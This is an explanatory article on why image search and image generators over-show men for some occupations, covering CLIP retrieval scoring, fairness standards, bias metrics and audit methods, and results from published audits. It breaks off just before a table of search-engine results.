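# Why image search shows mostly men for some jobs: training objectives, measurement and repair

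## How image search answers a query that does not describe the person

When someone searches for images of an occupation, the results mostly show people at work, whose age, skin tone and apparent gender are visible even though the query didn't mention them. In *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) searched for "Bus Driver" with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and every picture on the resulting page showed a man. Next to it they printed a second page for the same query with equal numbers of women and men, which they produced by changing how the system picks from its ranked images. They warn that the first page may suggest to viewers that only men do the job or are able to do it.

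The skew is smaller for other queries. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) used CLIP to search a test set of 1,000 Flickr photographs for "a person is cooking". Two of the top ten results showed women.

An underspecified query, often only a word or two long, leaves open attributes that every matching picture must show, such as gender and age. The words "bus driver" fit a woman of sixty as well as a man of thirty. "Female bus driver" specifies the driver's gender, so a page of men would be wrong. Wang and colleagues keep the two kinds of query apart for this reason. To get enough neutral queries for their tests, they rewrote photo captions, for example by changing "man" to "person" in a caption about a man in a red helmet on a moped.

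### Why a photograph cannot leave gender open

A description and a picture of the same scene leave out different things, and Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) build their analysis on this difference in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. English grammar lets a writer mention a boss without saying whether the boss is a man or a woman. German has separate words for a male and a female bus driver, so the same query can carry more information in that language. A photograph of the boss shows a face, hair, a build and clothes, and most viewers will infer a gender from them. Pictures also show many other details that a description can omit. The phrase "a man counting money in a car" doesn't specify a country, but a picture of the scene has to show some country's banknotes and a steering wheel on the left or the right.

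Hutchinson and colleagues mention exceptions, including stick figures, people facing away from the viewer and obscured faces. Kong and colleagues add cartoon characters and people whose clothing covers the face or body. An engine could fill a page with such pictures, but most of them would be of little use to a searcher who wanted to see a bus driver.

Each picture shows one driver, but a page of ten pictures can show ten different drivers, so the page as a whole can be as unspecific about the driver as the query was. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend something like this for systems that can return several images: for the query "a boss", the system would show a varied set of people that covers the possible readings of the phrase. The nature of photographs therefore explains why each result shows a driver of some apparent gender, but not why the gender is the same in all of them. The explanation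 for that lies in how the system chose the pictures.

A labeller who counts the men on a page usually has only looks to go on, so the count reflects apparent, or perceived, gender. This is the gender that viewers, or a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories), assign to a pictured person, and it may differ from the person's own identity. In one set of search results that Kong and colleagues used, crowd workers had marked each person as male or female. In another set, annotators could also answer that gender was not applicable or that they could not determine it, and the researchers treated those images as neutral. Wang and colleagues took their labels from captions. They counted an image as male if at least one caption contained a masculine word and none contained a feminine one, as female in the reverse case, and otherwise as neutral. They write that gender in their study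 means biological sex, but the caption writers described what they saw in the photographs, so in practice these labels are perceived gender too.

Most studies of image search use two gender categories, sometimes with a third for images that fit neither, so they don't count non-binary people. A labeller will put a photograph of a non-binary driver with the men, with the women, or in the third category with cartoons and covered faces. A page of results can therefore be rated as balanced while showing no non-binary people, and no one could tell from the data. Race labels are about as coarse, and often record only whether a person's skin looks fair or dark.

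### From the query to the page

Before anyone can search with a model such as CLIP, the operator needs a candidate pool, which is the set of images the search can choose from. This may be a thousand photographs in an experiment, and it runs to billions in a commercial engine.

One part of the model then turns every image in the pool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested, the list has about 500 entries. A second part turns the query into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both parts together on a very large set of images and accompanying texts from the internet, so that matching images and texts get embeddings that are close to each other.

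The similarity score measures that closeness. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two embeddings:

S(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

Here v is the embedding of the image and c the embedding of the query. The dot product v · c multiplies each entry of v by the corresponding entry of c and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths ‖v‖ and ‖c‖ removes the effect of the vectors' magnitudes, so only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with the query at (3, 4). An image at (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. An image at (5, 0) would score 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 and rank below it.

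The system computes this score for every image in the pool, sorts the images from highest to lowest, and shows the first K, called the top-K results, where K might be 10 or 100. The formula has no term for gender, and an image's score depends only on the query and that image. A photograph of a man in tenth place therefore scores the same whether the nine images above it show men or women.

CLIP dates from 2021, but researchers still search this way. *M³-VQA* (2026), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about pictures, uses CLIP embeddings and cosine similarity to fetch the ten knowledge base entries closest to a given image. Newer models extend the shared space to other media. Google DeepMind's Gemini Embedding 2, a point of comparison in *Fusion Embedding* (2026), uses one space for text, images, video, audio and documents.

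Commercial engines use the same technique but add a good deal to it. Microsoft's *Internet-Scale Deep Learning for Bing Image Search* describes a search engine that looks for pages containing the words of the query and also maps the query into a space shared with the images. Microsoft has since said that Bing's image search uses Turing Bletchley v3, its own image-text model. Microsoft's *Turing Bletchley* explains that an early version of the model was trained on images and their captions, with an objective that pulls matching pairs together.

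Whether a photograph ranks as a picture of a bus driver also depends partly on the text its publisher put with it. Google tells website owners that it works out the subject of an image from computer vision, the content of the page, captions, and alt text, which is a short description that a site's author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. The filename also offers a slight clue.

Search engines also consider how earlier users behaved. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) says that Bing considers which results people clicked, how long they stayed on them and whether they then rephrased the query. Bing's image search generally relies on the same parameters as its web search, and Microsoft lists these for images as relevance, quality, freshness, authority and popularity. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* also mentions aggregated data on how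 people interact with results, and adds that the weight of each factor changes with the query.

Neither company publishes its full formula, and Microsoft calls its own list a high-level overview. Witnesses in the US government's antitrust case against Google described signals ranging from simple click counts to deep-learning models, though for web pages and not specifically for images. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but narrowed the order to protect Google's proprietary ranking technology. Outsiders can therefore count the people on a Google or Bing results page but have to infer why the images ranked as they did. With CLIP, they can calculate the score of every photograph in a test set and see exactly why one outranked another.

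### Where a skew can enter

An image search engine scores a pool of images, then uses a rule to turn the scores into a page of results. Skew can enter through the pool, the scores or the rule. Kong and colleagues distinguish the pool from the model that produces the scores. The rule needs separate treatment because a designer can change it without changing the pool or the scores, as their second page of bus drivers shows.

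An imbalanced candidate pool can produce mostly male results even when the scores have no connection with gender. If the pool holds 100 suitable photographs of bus drivers and 90 show men, a page of ten results will show nine men on average, and about one page in three will show only men by chance.

Even if the pool contains equal numbers of women and men, the photographs of men may lie slightly closer to the words "bus driver" if the model learned from texts and images in which men and the job often appeared together. The photographs of men then get higher scores for reasons unrelated to whether they show a bus driver. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, pictures of men were concentrated among CLIP's higher scores for the query "engineer". In a commercial engine, page text and clicks also affect the final ranking score, so the habits of publishers or users could skew it too.

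The rule for choosing which pictures to show matters because sorting by score ignores the size of the differences. If fifty photographs of men score 0.31 and fifty photographs of women score 0.30, the top ten are all men, just as they would be if the photographs of women had scored 0.10. A rule that took the best remaining picture from each group in turn would show five women and five men, and each picture of a woman would score only 0.01 less than the picture of a man it replaced. Whether such a rule is fair, and to whom, is a separate question.

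All three routes can produce the same page of results, so someone who sees only the ten men cannot tell which route produced it. A repair aimed at the wrong one may achieve very little. For example, removing all gender information from the scores would still leave 90 men in the pool.

Image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, answer the same short queries by making a new picture to fit the words. A generator does not choose from existing photographs, so it has to supply a bus driver's face, hair and clothes itself, using patterns from its training images. Hutchinson and colleagues expected that a prompt such as "a boss addressing workers" might for this reason yield a boss who looks like a man. Bing offers both image search and DALL-E, and a person who types "bus driver" into either can get a screen of men, although the query did not specify gender. Both kinds of system must add an attribute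 that the input lacks, so it makes sense to study them together, even though the skew enters a generator by different routes.

The all-male page of bus drivers may be the result of a fault, or it may be what the system was designed to produce. The fault could be an unrepresentative pool of images, or an association the model learned that its designers would disown. But every picture on the page does show a bus driver, and the system did its task, which was to show the images with the highest scores. An engineer who accepts the first explanation will look for a defect to remove, while one who accepts the second will have to change the system's objective, and someone must then decide what a good page would look like.

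## Setting a standard and measuring the skew

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, describe three designs for a page of results: exaggerate the stereotype of a job, match the shares of women and men who do it, or show both groups in equal numbers. A fourth possibility is to match the shares in the candidate pool. An auditor has to pick a standard before calling a page skewed, because the same number of women can be too low under one standard and too high under another.

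### The case for each standard, and the objections

Exaggerating an occupation's gender imbalance may help some searchers, though few people would defend it as a goal. A searcher who needs a picture that others will recognise at a glance as a nurse or a builder may want the most typical one, and raters in one of Kay and colleagues' four studies preferred results that fitted the stereotype. But if men hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation and make up 98% of the page, someone who knows nothing about the occupation will wrongly think that women hardly ever do it. This exaggeration is called bias amplification, which means that a group imbalance is larger in the output than in the reference population.

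Matching the workforce is a form of proportional representation, the standard under which each group's share matches a stated reference. A searcher could then estimate the share of women among bus drivers from the results page and be about right. Suitable reference data can be hard to find, however. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, a 2018 audit of Google's image search, compared the results for 105 occupations with American labour statistics. The researchers also ran translated queries for 18 countries but couldn't get comparable workforce data for all of them, so they reported the share of women in those results without saying whether it was too high or too low.

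Even within one country, the figure depends on how the job is defined. Women were 28% of American chief executives in the 2017 labour statistics, but only 4.8% of Fortune 500 chief executives in a separate Pew study. A person who types "CEO" could mean either group. The choice of country matters for race too. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the output of three generators with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census, but they note that its output looks more like the world population, which has a much larger share of Asian people.

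A results page that accurately reflects a workforce can also show the effects of past exclusion. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether an image generator should reproduce that share or show a future with more equal representation. They leave the answer to the schools, companies and public bodies that choose the system.

Equal representation gives each group the same share of the results and needs no statistics. Wang and colleagues expect roughly equal numbers of women and men whenever a query doesn't mention gender. Kong and colleagues chose the same standard because a one-to-one ratio, unlike the shares in a collection of images, doesn't depend on how the images were collected. But equal shares can misrepresent a profession's gender balance. Women were about 2% of American plumbers in 2017, so a page that was half women would make them look 25 times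 as common as they were.

Equal shares also depend on which groups are listed. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image generators, sorts people into White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, so equal shares would make half of the people Asian. Mucher and colleagues use White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, with a remainder category, so equal shares would make at most a quarter of the people Asian.

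The candidate pool is the oldest of these references in search engine research. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) credits Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2002) with the principle that a fair search neither exaggerates nor marginalises any set of items in the database. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), which used Bing's image search, describes a similar rule called "equal opportunity", under which the number of images selected for each gender should be proportional to the number of candidates of that gender. This is a reasonable test of a ranking method, since no method can show photographs that the engine doesn't have. The comparison should use only the pictures that fit the query, because a pool that is half women overall could still contain very few female bus drivers.

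The objection is that a pool carries the bias of how it was collected. One of the pools that Kong and colleagues searched consisted of the top 100 Google results for each of 45 occupations. A results page with the same proportions as that pool would have reproduced whatever skew Google's ranking had at the time of collection. In practice, outsiders also cannot count a commercial search engine's pool. For an image generator, the nearest equivalent of a pool is its training images.

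A designer could also let the user choose the standard. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a generator whose user states a target, such as equal shares of several skin tone groups or the proportions of a particular region. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each group so that the pictures together meet the target. Anyone can check the output against the stated target. But a user who asks for a "demographically neutral" result gets equal shares unless they change the setting, so the designers still choose a standard for people who don't want to choose one.

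Mucher and colleagues point out that the US Supreme Court has held racial balancing unconstitutional, and that a public body might be compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets. They propose that public institutions measure how far a system's output differs from census data, without requiring any group to make up a particular share of it.

### One page, several verdicts

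Suppose a search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures, each of one person, and 20 of them show women. The table compares that 20% share with four references.

| Reference | Share of women | The page's 20% is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | 50% | 30 points too low |
| US chief executives, 2017 | 28% | 8 points too low |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 4.8% | about 15 points too high |
| A candidate pool with 20% women | 20% | exactly right |

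An auditor can use several references together to see where a skew comes from. Suppose that in another job women make up 40% of the workforce, 30% of the suitable photographs in the pool and 20% of the page. The page is 30 percentage points short of equality. Ten of those points come from the ranking, ten from what people photograph, publish and collect, and ten from who does the job. Changing the ranking could remove all 30 points, even though the ranking introduced only ten of them.

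### Formulas for the skew

Wang and colleagues measure the skew of a single query c with the formula

Δ_K(c) = (N_male − N_female) / (N_male + N_female)

N_male and N_female are the numbers of male and female images among the top-K results. If both are 0, the query's score, Δ_K, is 0. Otherwise the score runs from −1, when every gendered image is female, to 1, when every one is male. The share of women among the gendered images is (1 − Δ_K) / 2, so a score of 0.6 means 20% women. The overall measure, Bias@K, is the average of Δ_K over all queries.

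Kong and colleagues ignore the direction of the skew and divide by the total number of results:

B_K(c) = |N_male − N_female| / K

The average of this over all queries is AbsBias@K.

The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same system. Suppose a search for "engineer" returns nine men and one woman, and a search for "nurse" returns nine women and one man. The signed scores are +0.8 and −0.8, so Bias@10 averages to 0 and the system looks balanced. The absolute scores are both 0.8, so AbsBias@10 is 0.8. Bias@K shows whether a system favours men or women across all its queries, but it can miss strong stereotypes that point in opposite directions. To detect those, an auditor needs AbsBias@K or the score of each query.

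The denominators matter when some pictures show no identifiable gender. If ten results include three men, one woman and six cartoons, Wang and colleagues' formula gives (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, while Kong and colleagues' gives 2 / 10 = 0.2 because its denominator includes the cartoons. In some experiments, Kong and colleagues also report a signed score that divides by K and call it Bias@K, so two papers can use the same name for slightly different quantities.

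Chance alone also keeps absolute scores above zero. If every result were equally likely to show a woman or a man, AbsBias@10 would average about 0.25 and AbsBias@100 about 0.08. A score of 0.2 is therefore a sign of a skewed system on pages of a hundred pictures, but not on pages of ten.

Zero means equal numbers in both formulas, so they build in equal representation. To compare a page with some other reference, Mucher and colleagues use the total variation distance:

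TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of group x in the output, Q(x) is its share in the reference, and the sum runs over all groups. For the page with 20% women and a workforce with 28%, the distance is ½ (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. The formula works for any number of groups, which makes it convenient for measuring skew by race. However, it doesn't show the direction of the skew. A page with 36% women would also score 0.08, although the first page amplifies the imbalance in the workforce and the second reduces it.

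None of these formulas depends on the order of the pictures within the top K. Five men followed by five women score the same as the reverse, although many searchers look mainly at the first few results. To account for order, an auditor can calculate the score for several values of K. Another option, which Pew Research Center used, is to record how far down the page the first woman and the first man appear.

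### How to run an audit

An audit starts with a list of queries, which limits what its findings can cover. Pew's researchers began with 239 jobs and looked at the pictures that Google returned for each. Most of the pictures showed someone doing the work for only 106 of the jobs. Most results for "physical therapist", for example, showed people receiving care. The researchers dropped the other jobs, along with one that had too few images. This was sensible, but it means their results apply only to jobs that Google illustrates with workers. When translating queries into languages with masculine and feminine job titles, they used the masculine form if speakers also use it for people of unknown gender, such as the Spanish "cocinero" for a cook. Such a query may return more pictures of men than its English equivalent.

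Next, the auditor fixes the conditions of the search. The country, the language and the searcher's history can all affect the results, so it makes sense to set the first two, log out of any account and use a browser with no stored history. Pew set the country and language for each search. It also published the dates of its searches, 7 July to 13 September 2018, because the same search can return different results later.

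Then the auditor collects the top results for each query, up to a fixed number. Pew took up to 100 images per query and applied Google's photo filter, which is meant to remove drawings and computer-generated pictures. It excluded any search with fewer than 50 images that contained faces.

The next step is to label the people in the images, either by hand or with a classifier. The reliability of the labels depends partly on the categories. Two of Mucher's team labelled the race of the people in 300 generated pictures. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people, and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model that labelled the rest. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three fell to 0.463 on a related measure. The two people also disagreed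 with each other about that category, so better software wouldn't have solved the problem.

The auditor also needs a rule for pictures that show no people or several. Wang and colleagues labelled mixed groups and scenes without people as neutral, while Pew counted each person separately. Given a photograph of nine male engineers and one female colleague, Wang and colleagues would leave it out of the score, while Pew would count nine men and one woman. If the woman were not in the photograph, Wang and colleagues would count one male image and Pew would count nine men. Neither rule is wrong, but an auditor should state which one applies and use the same one before and after any repair.

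After these steps, the calculation is easy. What remains is to report how far chance and labelling mistakes could have moved the result.

### How much could be chance

The page of ten cooks on which Wang and colleagues found two women could, taken alone, have come from a balanced source. If each picture has an even chance of showing a woman, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of women and men. One contains no women, 10 contain one and 45 contain two, so the chance of two or fewer is 56 / 1,024, or about 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares compatible with the count, runs from about 3% to 56% women.

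This matters when someone searches for many jobs and then shows readers the worst page. Among 100 jobs in which women's true share is one half, five or six pages of ten pictures would have two women or fewer by chance, and another five or six would have two men or fewer. Larger pages make such skewed results much less likely. With 100 pictures and an even chance for each, the probability of 20 women or fewer is below one in a billion.

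These calculations treat the pictures as independent draws. Search results often aren't independent, because several may come from the same photo shoot or website, and the true uncertainty is then larger. For a claim about a whole search engine, the number of queries also matters, because even a thousand pictures of engineers test only one job.

### What a classifier's mistakes do to the count

Suppose a page shows 20 women and 80 men, and a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 18 of the women and 8 of the men as women, so the measured share of women is 26% instead of 20%. The classifier overcounts women because there are four times as many men to mislabel.

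Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the general rule. If p is the true share of women, and a_w and a_m are the chances that the classifier labels a woman and a man correctly, then on average

reported share = p × a_w + (1 − p) × (1 − a_m)

When the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, its mistakes push the reported share of women towards one half. This makes a skewed page look fairer than it is and a repair look less effective. If the true share of women rose from 20% to 50%, the classifier in the example would report a rise from 26% to 50%.

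Unequal accuracy can cause larger errors. Teo and colleagues tested a classifier that was right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men on faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator. Human labellers classed 64.2% of the faces as women, but the classifier classed only 53.2% as women, which would look close to balanced. Even their best classifier for these faces, with an average accuracy of about 97%, was off by 5% of the true value. Earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than that error.

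An auditor who knows the accuracy for each group can reverse the formula:

p = (reported share − (1 − a_m)) / (a_w + a_m − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20, the true share. For the StyleGAN2 faces, the correction moved the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%. But dividing by 0.80 also makes the margin of sampling error a quarter wider.

The correction depends on measuring the classifier's accuracy on pictures like those being audited. Pew's classifier was right for 95% of the labelled images set aside for testing, but for only 88% of a sample from the actual search results. If it were 88% accurate for both women and men, it would report 27.2% women on a page with 20%. A correction that assumed 95% accuracy would lower this only to 24.7%. Teo and colleagues, however, found that accuracy measured on real photographs was a good approximation for generated faces. Hand-labelling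 a few hundred of the audited pictures is safer.

### Skin tone and the problem of light

Racial categories are a poor guide to how light or dark a person's skin looks, so many audits record skin tone separately. For a long time the usual tool was the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It started with four types, and its author later added two darker ones. Researchers have criticised it for distinguishing light tones better than dark ones. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) used a newer ten-tone scale in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. One of them, the Harvard researcher Ellis Monk, had designed it to cover a wider range. A 36-tone chart also exists, but they argue that so many choices make the task harder for labellers and may reduce agreement.

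In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three people label photographs on the ten-tone Monk scale. Pairs of labellers chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one step of each other 88% of the time. An auditor can therefore put more trust in a comparison of broad groups, such as tones 1 to 3 against tones 8 to 10, than in a count of people at tone 6.

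Labellers from different places also see skin tones differently. In Schumann and colleagues' study, professional photographers in India mostly rated one pictured person's skin as tone 3 to 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two labellers from each of five regions, or at least ten ratings per picture instead of the usual three. An audit for one country might do better with labellers who live there.

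Software could measure the pixels directly and avoid these disagreements, but a pixel's colour depends on the light as well as the skin. A common pixel measure is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b* is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. When L* is 65 and b* is 15, the angle is 45 degrees. If a dimmer lamp lowers L* to 55 and b* stays the same, the angle falls to about 18 degrees, although the person's skin has not changed. The formula also leaves out the red–green part of the colour, which, according to Matias and colleagues, causes systematic errors.

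Strong light has the opposite effect. Matias and colleagues warn that intense light can make someone with the darkest Monk tone, 10, look like a 3. *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of how faithfully virtual humans reproduce the skin in photographs, compared three lighting set-ups. Errors for the lightest skin were similar under all three, but the median error for the darkest skin rose from about 11 under one set-up to 54 under another. An audit that relied on raw pixels could therefore get the number of dark-skinned people badly wrong while counting light-skinned people fairly well. The Monk scale itself is not a fixed reference, because its colours come from uncalibrated lighting, as *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out.

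People can learn to allow for lighting when they judge skin tone. After training, the labellers in Schumann and colleagues' study were as close to Monk's own ratings for badly lit pictures as for well-lit ones, differing by 0.78 steps on average. Software can partly correct for lighting too. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of two commercial image generators, Balestri (2026) estimated the colour of the light from each picture's background, adjusted the whole image, and then measured only the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows and lips. This did not remove the effect of make-up. The generators often gave women blush and warm-toned cheeks, which made their skin measure darker, so make-up may explain part of the difference in skin tone between women and men.

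### Auditing an image generator

An image generator can return a woman the first time it is given a prompt and a man the next, so auditors run the same prompt many times and treat the pictures as a sample to estimate how often each appears. Balestri made 400 pictures per prompt with each generator, and Mucher and colleagues made 100. The nine earlier audits that Mucher and colleagues compare with their own used between 6 and 10,000. If the true share of women is 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 pictures and about 4 with 400.

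A good audit uses several wordings of a prompt and many pictures of each. Balestri gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four phrases that most people would consider interchangeable. "A human being" produced 99% men, and "someone" produced 27.5%. An auditor who tried only one phrase could have generated enough pictures to measure its share precisely and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the generator.

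The wording also affects how well the auditor can label the results. Mucher and colleagues asked for an ID-style portrait of exactly one person facing the camera in front of a clean background, which makes race and skin tone easier to judge. But few users would type such a prompt, and a picture of a busy courtroom might show a different mix of people.

*BiasIG* uses 47,040 prompts, with eight pictures for each. Luo and colleagues report that one picture per prompt gave nearly the same overall scores as eight, because the averages cover so many prompts. For a single job, though, eight pictures are too few to tell a share of 20% from one of 40%.

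The benchmark separates implicit prompts such as "a nurse", which leave identity open, from explicit ones such as "a male nurse", as Wang and colleagues do with queries. The score for an explicit prompt is the share of pictures that match the description. For an implicit prompt, an auditor can only compare the distribution over many pictures with a standard. A generator can do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other, and a single combined score would hide the difference. If it draws only men for "a construction worker" but reliably draws a woman when the prompt specifies one, users can get the picture they want, and the fault is in the default. If it draws a man even when the prompt specifies a woman, it has failed to follow an instruction, which is an error under any standard.

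For the implicit prompts, Luo and colleagues use world population figures as the general reference and American labour statistics for occupations. They cite evidence that the gender and age make-up of occupations is broadly similar across developed economies, but they call their references "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets".

Their implicit score needs careful reading. It compares the generated shares p with the reference shares q by cosine similarity, then rescales the result:

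S = ½ ((p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1)

Shares are never negative, so the score cannot fall below 0.5. If the reference is half women and half men, a generator that draws only men still scores 0.85, or 85 out of 100. The eight generators in the study scored between 82 and 89 overall, with sex, race and age combined. These scores can rank generators, but a score in the high eighties doesn't mean a generator is close to its reference.

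Luo and colleagues also try to separate two causes of skew by using prompts with opposite meanings, such as "rich" and "poor". A generator that draws too many White people for both words probably has a general default, which may come from training images with too few people of other groups. One that draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" has linked race with wealth. Their manifestation factor starts at 0.5, falls with evidence of a general default and rises with evidence of a link. All eight generators scored between 0.62 and 0.66, so on this measure learned associations outweighed the general default. Luo and colleagues suggest correcting such associations by separating the concepts inside the model, and correcting a general default with more diverse training data.

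## What audits of search engines have found

In July 2013, Kay and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations, from bartender to welder, and compared the share of women in the images with the share in American labour statistics for 2012. Many later audits follow this design. This comparison was the first of four studies in their 2015 paper. In the other three, they examined how the images portrayed women and men, asked people to rate pages of results, and tested whether seeing a page changes a viewer's idea of who does the job.

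### Women in pictures of jobs

In the best-known result, women made up 11% of the people in the images for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. "Author" was another extreme case, with 25% women in the images and 56% in the profession. The images for telemarketers overrepresented women, at 64% compared with 50% in the job. But for nearly half of the 45 occupations, including engineer and pharmacist, the two shares were within five percentage points of each other. In *Who's a CEO?*, the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Langston (2015) quotes Kay as "surprised at how good the image search results were".

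Across the 45 jobs, Google seemed to exaggerate stereotypes slightly, showing even more men for jobs that men dominate and even more women for jobs that women dominate. The evidence was weak, since a pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time even if there were no exaggeration (p = 0.06). Women were also slightly underrepresented overall. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the people pictured would have been women.

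Five years later, Pew Research Center found a similar gap in its larger set of 105 jobs. Women were 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the workers. Their share of the people pictured was below their share of the workers in 57% of the jobs and above it in 42%. The shortfall was concentrated in a few jobs. In the ten with the largest gaps, it averaged 33 percentage points. For "chief executive", women were 10% of the people pictured and 28% of the workers, almost the same as Kay and colleagues' figures for "CEO". Women also appeared further down the page. On average, the first man appeared in the second picture and the first woman in about the fourth.

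Unlike Kay and colleagues, however, Pew found that image results tended to be less skewed by gender than the jobs themselves. In 38% of the jobs, at least four in five workers were the same gender, but only 21% of the results pages were that lopsided. Women made up 9% of the people in pictures of plumbers and 2% of actual plumbers. For truck drivers, the figures were 15% and 6%.

The classifier's mistakes may explain much of this, since they push uneven proportions towards 50%. If it classified 88% of women and 88% of men correctly, a page on which 6% of the truck drivers were women would be measured at about 17%, more than Pew reported. A page with 15% women would be measured at 23% and would no longer count as dominated by men. Correcting for these mistakes would lower women's overall share of the pictures from 40% to about 37%, so the gap with the workforce may have been closer to nine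 points than to six. A search engine that roughly follows the workforce could therefore produce both the slight exaggeration that Kay and colleagues found and the apparent diversity in Pew's results.

Two later studies added race or skin tone. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) compared newer Google results with those from 2013. Labellers judged 52% of the images to show fair-skinned people and 10% to show dark-skinned people, and the rest had no usable label. For every occupation, most of the top images showed fair-skinned people of the stereotypical gender, whatever the share of Black workers in the job. *An Image of Society* (2021) compared search results with the American workforce of 2020. For a field with 50% women, the results showed 42% women. People of colour made up 16% of those pictured, also below their share of the workforce.

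Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues made the largest count in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). They used all 3,495 English words for kinds of people in WordNet, a database of word meanings. These include occupations such as "physicist" and social roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each word, using new accounts and servers in New York, and paid 6,392 people to label the faces. Repeating the searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto gave the same overall result.

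The study uses a score from −1 (all female) to 1 (all male), as Wang and colleagues do. Across the 685 occupations it could match to census data, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. On average, women made up about 42.5% of the people in an occupation's images and 46% of its workers.

| Audit | Images from | Women in the images | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
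| Kay and colleagues | 2013 | about 45% | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | 2018 | 40% | 46% |
| *An Image of Society* | 2020 | 42% | 50% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 2020 | about 42.5% | 46% |

The rows with a workforce figure of 50% are estimates for a job split evenly between women and men, and the other two are averages over all the jobs in the audit. Because the audits also covered different jobs and labelled the pictures differently, the table can't show whether the gap grew or shrank between 2013 and 2020. But in all four, women's average share of the pictures was lower than their share of the workforce, by three to eight percentage points. That image search somewhat underrepresents women on average is among the best-established findings in this field. The error for a particular job can still be very large, as "CEO" shows.

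### Are pictures more skewed than text?

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared the images with news articles. They expected the articles to be less gendered, because text can leave a person's gender unstated. They measured this with word embeddings, which place words close together if they often appear together in articles. A job scores as male if its embedding is closer to words such as "he" and "man" than to "she" and "woman". Over 2,986 categories, the average score was 0.03 in Google News and 0.14 in Google Images.

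The two scores have the same range but measure different things. The image score comes from counting faces. The text score measures closeness between words, which the researchers rescaled so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male one scored 1. The numbers therefore don't show that pictures contain four or five times as much bias as text. The researchers report that the difference persisted under other ways of rescaling and with several other language models, which makes its direction more credible than its size.

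They also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. On average, the images were 0.025 more male than people expected and the text was 0.084 less male, so the images were closer to people's expectations. For the occupations with census data, the average was 0.08 in the census, zero in the text and 0.15 in the images, so the text and images differed from the census by about the same amount in opposite directions.

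### Searches for a person, a politician or a victim

Gendered job titles make it hard to compare countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, avoided this problem by searching Google for "person". In Spanish, "la persona" can be a man or a woman. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis connected through servers in 37 countries in August 2021, searched for the word in each country's main language and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. Three months later, another assistant did the same in 52 countries.

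Men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and only about 30% in Belgium. The share tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by the World Economic Forum's index of education, health, work and political power. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. The correlation doesn't show that inequality caused the skew.

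Google's results also varied with the wording of the query. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) tested Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex in March 2021. They ran 240 automated browsers from London, Ohio and California, which entered the same English queries at the same time, and used only images with a single face.

They report odds ratios, which divide the odds that an image shows a woman by the odds that it shows a man. If the share of women is p, the odds for men are the inverse of those for women, so the ratio equals (p / (1 − p))². Google's ratio of 0.188 for "intelligent person" therefore means about 30% women, which matches their chart. Converting all their ratios this way gives the following shares of women.

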